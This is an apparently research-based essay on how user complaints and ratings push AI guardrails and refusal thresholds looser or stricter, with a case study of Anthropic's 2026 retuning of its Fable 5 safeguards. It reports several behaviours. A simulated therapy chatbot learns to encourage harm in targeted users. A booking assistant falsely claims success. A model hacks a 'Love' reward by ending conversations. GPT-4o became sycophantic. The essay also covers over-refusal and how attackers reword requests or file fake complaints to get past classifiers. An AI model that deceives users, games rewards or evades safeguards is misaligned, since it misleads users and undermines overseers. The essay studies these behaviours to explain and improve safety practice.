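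Related research on selective labels studies decisions such as hiring. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far retraining on such data can go wrong. In its example, everyone who applies for a loan would repay it, but the lender accepts only the 10% of applicants who have a certain feature and sees all of them repay. Retraining on these cases pushes the weight on that feature as high as the model allows, while complete data would push it as low as possible.

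More data of the same kind would not correct the lender's mistake, because that data never includes the refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues propose estimating a range for each unseen outcome and training against the worst case within it. In simulated lending, this came close to the results of training on complete data. A provider that followed the same principle would assume the highest plausible number of unreported misses instead of zero. How well this works depends on how narrow a range the provider can justify.

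Designers have begun to build AI guardrails that learn from user reports. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that turns reported mistakes into written policies and leaves the underlying guardrail unchanged. The system applies a broad policy only after enough reports support it, about five if none contradict it. In tests with 50 or 60 cases a day over 5 or 10 days, it scored an average of 0.962 out of 1, compared with 0.818 without adaptation. It still scored 0.917 when a random 20% of the reports were reversed.

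These tests leave out the main difficulty because the system received a report of every error in the simulation, so it learned about misses as reliably as about false alarms. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically noisy. Requiring five reports protects against one mistaken user, but not against a steady stream of complaints from one side. Operators can require more evidence for policies that allow requests than for policies that refuse them, but the tests did not show how well this controls the balance between false alarms and misses.

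### Where the model breaks down

Real companies do not adjust thresholds by formula. A product team may ignore a thousand complaints and then act on one from a large customer, or loosen a guardrail before a launch when nobody has complained. Unlike the formula, a team can also refuse to raise the threshold above a certain level, whatever users say. The model describes the direction of the pressure on these decisions.

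The model also uses a constant complaint rate. People who tire of false alarms may stop reporting them, which removes the pressure to loosen the guardrail and so makes it stricter. If the share of false alarms that bring a complaint fell from 1% to 0.1%, the threshold in the top row of the table would settle at about 2.0 instead of 2.7, and 49% of harmful requests would get through instead of 75%. Alarm fatigue can also weaken a guardrail, because some users click through its warnings. If annoyed users cancel their subscriptions instead of complaining, the provider may respond to the lost revenue much as it would to complaints.

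The mixture of requests also changes over time. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that gave much higher harmfulness scores to one standard set of harmful prompts than to another, so a threshold that worked well on the first set could protect less on the second. A provider's threshold may likewise become less suitable as misuse changes from one year to the next.

Attackers make this worse by deliberately changing their behavior. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) studies people who alter what they submit to get a favorable decision from a system with one-sided feedback. Suppose attackers reword their requests so that the average harmful score falls from 2 to 1. More misses are discovered, but the threshold tightens only from 2.67 to about 2.60, and the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 75% to about 94%. If the loose guardrail instead attracted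 twice as many harmful requests, the threshold would tighten to about 2.47, but the number getting through would still rise from 750 a day to about 1,360.

Attackers could also raise the threshold by filing fake complaints. In the top row of the table, known misses can never exceed 50 a day, because that is 5% of all harmful requests. Fifty fake complaints a day would therefore be enough to remove the resting point and keep the threshold rising indefinitely. If a known miss counted 100 times as much, attackers would need 5,000 fake complaints a day. A provider that checks complaints before acting on them would be much harder to manipulate, but it would have to tell false alarms from correct blocks.

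People other than the user, such as victims, police, journalists and safety researchers, usually report the known misses, and what they report is far from a random 5%. A researcher who publishes a way around a guardrail can prompt a quick response even if no one has used it to cause harm, while thousands of small frauds may never be traced to the AI system that helped with them. So b varies between kinds of harm, and a guardrail adjusted in response to reports could end up strict about misuse that makes the news and loose about misuse that leaves no visible trail. Some misses are also discovered only months later, so the provider may be tightening its guardrail in response to misses that occurred under a threshold it has already changed.

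## What user ratings say about refusals, and what models learn from them

When a provider trains a chatbot on its users' reactions, the feedback changes the chatbot's own refusals, and there is no threshold to reset. Providers usually first train a reward model to predict which answers people will like and score them accordingly, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. If people dislike being refused, even when the refusal is right, the reward model may learn to give refusals lower scores, and the chatbot may learn to refuse less.

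### What people react to

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and AI models, and used another model to classify each user's next message. About 82% of these messages gave no feedback on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that more than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues looked for clear criticism.

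Refusals don't seem to be the main cause of complaints. Liu and colleagues sampled conversations from WildChat and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Fewer than 3% of the answers were refusals, and the share was about the same whether the user's next message was positive, negative or chosen at random. However, software sorted the messages into positive, negative and no feedback, and in full conversations it agreed with human labels only 55% of the time. Errors on that scale could hide a real difference in refusal rates. Many of the answers also came from 2023 models, which may have refused different things than newer models do.

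Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than other requests. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Some people on Chatbot Arena also used praise to coax a model into breaking its safety rules.

A rating measures how well an answer suited the person who asked for it, but not harm to anyone else, such as the victim of a fraud that the chatbot helped to plan. This makes ratings a riskier guide than complaints for loosening guardrails. A miss that nobody reports does not move the threshold in the complaint-driven model, but when a chatbot is trained on ratings, the same miss can earn a thumbs-up and make further misses more likely.

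### How people rate a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot answers each. Every question came with a motive for the participant to imagine, such as wanting classic jokes for a light-hearted book or as material for insults. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance.

Participants preferred full compliance whatever motive they were assigned. They reacted worse to a refusal when that motive was malicious, and refusing was therefore correct, than when it was harmless. If real users behave the same way, they give refusals the lowest ratings when refusing is right. But people assigned a malicious motive may not react like people who actually have one. The researchers also made sure that no answer contained harmful content, so no participant was rating actual help with a crime.

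Of the alternatives to full compliance, people most liked what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it. It cut the negative reaction by more than half compared with a flat refusal. OpenAI's "safe completions" follow a related idea. In the study, though, the partial answers included no notice that anything was missing. A user with a harmless purpose might not notice the omission, so complaints could fall even if the guardrail was wrong just as often.

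The researchers also scored the answers with five existing reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often scored partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, and several gave flat refusals their top score when the user's motive was malicious. Training on users' ratings could therefore change how a model refuses as well as how often.

People may even prefer a wrong answer to no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people saw a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals to 18 general-knowledge questions. Participants recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when the chatbot refused two of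 the 18 questions, but only to 1.4 when it refused four, an increase that was not statistically significant. Explanations may therefore help less when refusals are more frequent.

These refusals expressed a lack of knowledge, not a safety concern. But Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pasch that found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds.

Refusals hardly affected participants' overall opinion of the chatbot, but they greatly lowered the ratings of individual answers. A company that trained on those ratings would therefore have picked up a large negative effect, even if its product survey showed no significant one. Nahar and colleagues conclude that dissatisfaction alone is not enough reason to relax a refusal policy.

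### What 572 corrected complaints changed

Peng and colleagues tested what a reward model learns from this dislike of refusals. They collected about 186,000 answers from WildChat and labeled each on a scale from 1 (the user rejected the answer) to 4 (the answer clearly satisfied the user). They discarded ambiguous cases, but also recovered some praise from unclear messages that were close to positive ones on the same topic.

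Some of the complaints were unfair, because the model had been right to refuse. To find these, the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, whether each answer was a refusal and whether the request was harmful. They corrected the label only if both were true, so complaints about refusals of harmless requests stood. They corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

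They then trained the reward model with and without each of these steps and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks which of two answers the model scores higher. One part uses sensitive prompts for which a refusal is the better answer, and another uses normal prompts for which a helpful answer is better.

| Training data | Prefers justified refusals | Prefers helpful answers to normal prompts | Chat | Math | Code |
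|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair complaints corrected, hidden praise added | 90.4% | 72.0% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% |
| Hidden praise added only | 28.5% | 97.0% | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| Unfair complaints corrected only | 68.3% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% |
| Neither | 39.7% | 95.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% |

With the unfair complaints corrected, the reward model scored a justified refusal higher than an answer 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% without the correction. But the correction also reduced how often it scored the helpful answer to a normal prompt higher, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

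The formulas for discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) can separate the two effects if a preference for refusing counts as a flag and the worse answer to a normal prompt is always a refusal. Under these assumptions, the correction raised d′ from 1.3 to 1.9 and lowered c from 1.2 to −0.4, so the reward model became somewhat better at telling the cases apart and much stricter. Its scores for chat, math and code changed by at most one percentage point, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the problem.

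This is the most direct test so far of whether ordinary complaints can teach a model to undervalue refusals, because the two versions differed only in how the researchers handled a few hundred complaints about justified refusals. Surveys show that people dislike refusals, and logs show that they sometimes praise a model for complying, but neither shows what a model learns as a result.

One likely reason so few examples had such a large effect is that the reward model's training data contained few refusals of any kind. In Liu and colleagues' sample, refusals made up less than 1% of WildChat answers. At that rate, the 186,000 would include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the 572 would account for at least 30% of them.

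The size of the effect is uncertain. The correction raised the preference for justified refusals by 62 points with the hidden praise but only 29 without it, although the praise had no obvious connection with refusals. Peng and colleagues report one result for each setting, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of the difference. The correction also relies on gpt-oss-120b to judge what is harmful, so it replaces some users' standards with those of another company's model.

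The reward model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and was tested on a benchmark rather than as a deployed guardrail. Peng and colleagues also trained a chatbot with their corrected reward models, and its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. But none of those tests measured refusals, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the uncorrected version. The experiment therefore shows that unfair complaints can bias a reward model, but not how much of that bias would reach the chatbot's users.

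### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Providers usually combine several rewards, so a reward biased against refusals does not necessarily make a chatbot permissive. Meta tried such a combination, with one reward based on the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples.

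The reward model sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly. Their result may differ from WildReward's because WildReward corrected such cases instead of removing them. Removing refusals that received no hearts gives the reward model no examples of refusals that deserve a high score.

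The researchers relied on a separate safety reward instead. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a different weight on Love. Each reward had its own set of prompts, with deliberately harmful requests for safety and requests from ordinary use for Love.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
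|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The version with a weight of 0.1 looks slightly looser, with fewer false refusals and more violations. By the same formulas, its d′ is about 2.2, almost the same as that of the version without the Love reward. But if pressure for hearts was steadily wearing down refusals, tripling the weight should have increased violations further, and it did not. Han and colleagues do not give the number of test prompts, so differences of about one percentage point could also be chance. The bias against refusals had at most a small effect on the finished chatbot.

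The other side effects were easier to see. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It said "bye" in 2.8% of answers at the highest Love weight, up from 0.72% without it. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye several times while the user was still typing. This is called reward hacking, when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

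Han and colleagues also suggest using the Love score to decide which new versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, the predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. They recommend combining it with safety checks. A release test based on hearts alone would count against a version that had become better at refusing harmful requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

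The balance between rewards can also fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

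Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if nobody intends this. Suppose the primary signal makes up 80% of the total reward, and a developer adds a new signal a quarter as large as the old total. The primary signal's share then falls to 64%. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the actual shift could have been larger or smaller.

The tests before launch gave little warning. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given the new version with those of other users. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up could be expected to do well on these measures, and the results could not show whether users' approval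 was a good guide.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call." The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

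OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

The failure was sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report that refusals weakened. Its safety tests could already block a launch and focused mostly on malicious users, so they would have been more likely to catch a model that had started complying with harmful requests than one that had become sycophantic. The case shows that user ratings can help upset a balance that another reward was maintaining, even while the usual measures of success look good. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

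OpenAI recognized the problem within days, partly from user feedback. Such feedback would be much less likely to reveal that a model had started helping fraudsters.

### When approval is the only reward

Simulations show how far a model can go when it is trained on user approval alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on ratings from users played by other AI models.

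In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, and approved of answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot gave such encouragement and sometimes offered practical advice. This could happen gradually. A model's answers to the same message vary, and slightly more supportive ones earned better ratings. Training made those answers more common, and the next round built on that change. This is a form of threshold erosion, although the trained refusal had no visible threshold.

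When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in their background and give it to them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. An average over all users would barely show the change.

In another setting, a booking assistant ran into an error that the user could not see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error brought worse ratings. The same problem could affect coding agents, whose users rate the result without reading every command.

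Two countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These results are best read as an early warning. The model was small and is now old, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm to see what would happen. Nobody knows how many real users rate answers this way. Han and colleagues later ran a live test that combined real users' reactions with a separate safety reward, and they found nothing so extreme.

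### Fewer false refusals, but no count of misses

Meta has also described a more cautious use of users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers based the main reward on trained annotators' judgments because they found users' reactions too noisy. They used reactions only to help choose training examples, by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

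Annotators' judgments can also mislead if a model is trained too hard on them. On conversations from real users, a reward model rated the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin. But in a live test, one measure of engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Over the 15 versions, false refusals in user conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. The rate rose in some middle versions, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overcautious safety training, but later rounds brought it down again. Throughout the project, annotators had to say whether each answer was a false refusal, so the developers regularly received evidence of that kind of error.

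Meta also required each new version to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, before release. But Nie and colleagues track 12 measures across versions, and none is a count of harmful requests that the model answered, so the fall in false refusals could reflect either better discrimination or a looser threshold. If d′ had stayed at 2 while false refusals fell from 20% to 5%, misses would have risen from 12% to 36%. Keeping misses at 12% would have required d′ to rise to 2.8.

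## How the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 were retuned in 2026

Anthropic changed the guardrails of Claude Fable 5 and its successors at least five times between June and November 2026. It made them deliberately strict at launch, then tightened them once and loosened them several times. Some changes followed complaints, one followed a reported bypass, and the later ones came with new versions of the model. Anthropic explained most of the changes publicly, so outsiders can trace how the guardrails developed.

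### The launch design and its safety margin

Fable 5 came out on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of vetted organizations. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers who used the model through their own software got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

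Anthropic places requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. A classifier set to start blocking exactly where the ambiguous requests begin would let some of them through by mistake. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra range the safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from small bypasses, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary gets only answers of little use for an attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A more accurate classifier could use a smaller margin without missing more of the requests it should block.

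The block covered almost all of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that to be enough, partly because its models had become useful for real research. In one of its tests, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill helps in designing gene therapies and might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

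Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 acknowledges that the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended this choice, arguing that for most users the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That is a good argument for a wide margin at launch, but it doesn't settle how quickly to narrow it.

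### What the published rates count

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation classifiers together. It includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-alarm rate. A session with twenty fallbacks counts the same as a session with one.

The average also does not show the large differences between users. SecurityBrief US quotes a practitioner who took the 5% for a false-positive rate and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the guardrail far more often. That finding and the average can both be true, because if 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the average would still be below 5%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, fallback rates varied widely between benchmarks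 and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench.

A second figure, 0.03% of traffic, is for a fourth safeguard, aimed at people building the most advanced language models. At launch, instead of rerouting traffic, this safeguard made Fable 5's answers worse without telling the user, so the 5% does not include it.

The launch announcement does not include separate rates for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives the later reductions in each area as percentages, and without public starting rates, nobody outside the company can convert them into numbers of requests.

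### The backlash over false alarms and a hidden safeguard

Users complained at once that harmless requests triggered the safeguards. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being passed to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" also triggered the safeguards. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

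The hidden safeguard caused more anger than the false alarms, although it affected far less traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and policy experts objected within hours of the release. They mainly complained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the model's best work. Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make this safeguard visible and have it fall back to Opus 4.8, like the other safeguards.

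Anthropic expected the visible safeguards to cause more false alarms. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (frb1) reproduces the company's explanation to developers. An attacker who meets a visible safeguard knows immediately that the attempt has failed and can reword the request until it passes. To withstand this probing, the classifier has to block a wider range of requests. Attackers can't easily tell whether a hidden safeguard has acted, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly.

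In the worked example, a threshold of 1 catches 84% of harmful requests and flags 16% of harmless ones. Suppose attackers use the notices to reword harmful requests until they score 1 on average instead of 2. To catch 84% of them again, the provider must lower the threshold to 0, which flags half of all harmless requests.

Anthropic said the hidden version would have had "very few false positives," but users could not have checked this. Someone who wrongly received a weakened answer would not have known to complain, because they would have seen no sign of the guardrail. Secrecy therefore removes the pressure that complaints create, but also one way to find mistakes.

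These complaints led to a change that Anthropic expected to make the guardrail block more harmless requests, so complaints do not always loosen guardrails. But in the same statement, the company said it was tuning the biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often, and it asked users to report mistaken blocks, which would help with the tuning.

### A reported bypass and a stricter classifier

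On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

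The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic said the bypass had reached only the safety margin. Its tests found that several less capable models could produce the same results, and it described the work the bypass exposed as routine defense. Even so, a single report of a fairly minor miss led to the product going offline for nearly three weeks and to a stricter guardrail for programmers everywhere, while many users were asking for a looser one. In the model of a complaint-driven threshold, this amounts to giving one known miss an enormous weight because of the government's reaction rather than any measured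 harm.

Anthropic then tried to make such reactions more predictable. In July, the company proposed rating the severity of cybersecurity bypasses on a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

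The July post also set out what the cybersecurity classifiers should stop.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
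| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

By these definitions, the block on "write secure code" in June and the extra flags on debugging in July were mistakes. But when the classifier blocks a penetration tester, it is doing what Anthropic intended, even if the tester's work is honest, so a more accurate classifier would not help. Access would have to depend on who is asking, which is the purpose of Anthropic's verification programs for professionals.

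### The loosening of the biology safeguards

On August 7, Anthropic announced that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block and describing harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

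Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Blocked biology questions now went to the newer Opus 5, which gave users better answers after a false alarm but did not change which questions were blocked.

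Anthropic presented the change as an improvement, while Constantin (2026) called it a loosening in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at subtle distinctions and that its boundary had moved to allow more. The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not publish a miss rate for either version.

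By itself, the 85% reduction in fallbacks is very little evidence about safety. Suppose the launch classifier flagged 95% of harmless biology requests and had a d′ of 2. Both numbers are invented, though the first fits Anthropic's statement that the classifier blocked almost all biology queries. If nearly all fallbacks were false alarms, an 85% reduction would leave about 14% of harmless requests flagged. The number of harmful requests it missed would then depend on how much the classifier had improved.

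| Classifier | Harmless biology requests flagged | Misses per 10,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, d′ of 2 | 95% | 1 |
| After the update, no improvement (d′ of 2) | 14% | 1,760 |
| After the update, d′ of 3 | 14% | 270 |
| After the update, d′ of 4 | 14% | 17 |
| After the update, d′ of 4.7 | 14% | 1 |

Users would notice the same 85% reduction in all four updated versions. The exact miss counts depend on the far ends of the bell curves, which are a poor guide to rare events, but their range shows how much misses could vary under the same published figure. A guardrail that blocks almost everything misses very little, so unblocking most of biology probably added some misses even if the classifier became much better.

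### Was it threshold erosion?

In the August update, Anthropic made one large, announced change after reviewing its rules and testing the result on harmful content. This does not look like threshold erosion, in which misses rise without anyone deciding to accept them. Anthropic had also said at launch that it hoped to narrow the biology block as soon as possible, so the plan did not come from complaints, though they may have sped up the change.

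The evidence is weaker on whether Anthropic knew how many more harmful requests the classifier would miss. "Generally trigger" could describe a classifier that catches 80% of harmful requests as well as one that catches 99%. Anthropic may well have measured the increase in misses privately, in which case it made an informed decision, though outsiders cannot see how many more misses it accepted. If it only confirmed that the classifier usually worked, it could have accepted a larger increase than it realized.

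Anthropic learns what its safeguards miss from sources besides public scandals. Security researchers submit bypasses through a reporting program, and Anthropic checks conversations after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of each conversation right after its reply. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

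These checks can make a guardrail stricter even when users report only false alarms. But the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not measure how much misuse both classifiers miss. It also covers many kinds of potential harm, so it cannot replace the missing biology figure.

### Fable 5.1 and better evidence on cybersecurity

The next large change to the cybersecurity safeguards came on September 1 with Fable 5.1. MacRumors (2026) reports that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the 60% as a reduction in interventions per session for some users, which would also include correct blocks.

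Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the same reduction made in August, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. A second 85% cut would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

Anthropic reported that its new cybersecurity classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in its test set, while blocking significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's had. Fable 5.1 was about as hard to break as Fable 5 for an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model and rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying and never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They got one in four sessions with the help of a second, less capable model.

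Together, these results suggest that the safeguards got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which the biology announcement could not show. They are less informative about small changes in how many harmful requests the safeguards miss. If a classifier already catches everything in a test set, the test cannot show further improvement, and it may be too easy to reveal a slight decline. Anthropic also ran the tests or hired the testers itself.

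Part of the reduction came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for security flaws, because Anthropic believes these searches help defenders more than attackers. In July, Anthropic had planned to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. The September policy still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often lack the source code and have to work from the compiled version.

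Such a change complicates comparisons over time. A successful search for a difficult flaw in source code would have counted as a miss in July but was permitted in September. The measured miss rate could therefore stay the same while the model answered requests that Anthropic had previously wanted to stop. Anthropic announced the new rule and gave reasons for it, so the change isn't erosion, but it would not show up in a record of miss rates alone.

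Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor. The company expected Fable 5.1 to continue flagging more harmless work than Opus 5.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reduce the interruptions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Losing customers can put pressure on a provider even if those customers never complain.

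### Fable 5.2 and the complaints that remain

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that blocked requests fell by 55% in early tests and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the previous model's. This figure can't be combined with September's 60% reduction to calculate a total decrease, because the 60% covered cybersecurity false alarms in one product, while the 55% covered blocked requests.

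A company carrying out its original plan would be expected to loosen very strict safeguards repeatedly. The complaint-driven model also predicts repeated loosening when the threshold starts far below its resting point. The two explanations differ mainly in what happens later. A company following a plan should stop loosening when the safeguards start to miss too much, even if users are still complaining.

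Users still complain, particularly about cybersecurity. In the autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warned that people doing security work with Fable 5 or 5.1 should expect "high fallback rates." The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. As of September, Anthropic's false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, and higher in other areas, including cybersecurity.

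./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November 19, describes an engineer asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. He objected to applying for an exemption because it would take days and require identification. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He does not name the Claude model, so the case can't be used to judge Fable 5.2.

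Fixing a known flaw is benign under the July definitions, so this was probably a false alarm. The engineer argues that criminals can switch to unrestricted models just as easily. That casts doubt on the value of blocking anything those models do equally well, but not on the value of blocking abilities that only the strongest models have. When a user leaves, Anthropic also can no longer see the request, whether it was harmless or not.

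## What other companies changed after complaints and after harm

Other companies have loosened guardrails after complaints about false alarms and tightened them after deaths and lawsuits. They have seldom published figures for both false alarms and missed harms, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a change made a guardrail better at distinguishing harmful from harmless content or just made it stricter or looser. The main exception is Meta, which relaxed the filters on Facebook and Instagram in 2025 and has since reported on both mistaken removals and harmful posts.

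Complaints about over-refusal go back at least to 2023, when users mocked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process. In March 2024, Anthropic promoted its Claude 3 models as much less likely to refuse harmless requests, and Meta promoted Llama 3 in much the same way a month later.

The main changes since then have gone in both directions.

| Date | Change | Stated or apparent trigger | Direction | Public figures on its errors |
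|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Google stops applying its adjustable filters by default to new Gemini models for developers | Letting developers choose their own settings | Looser | None specific to the change |
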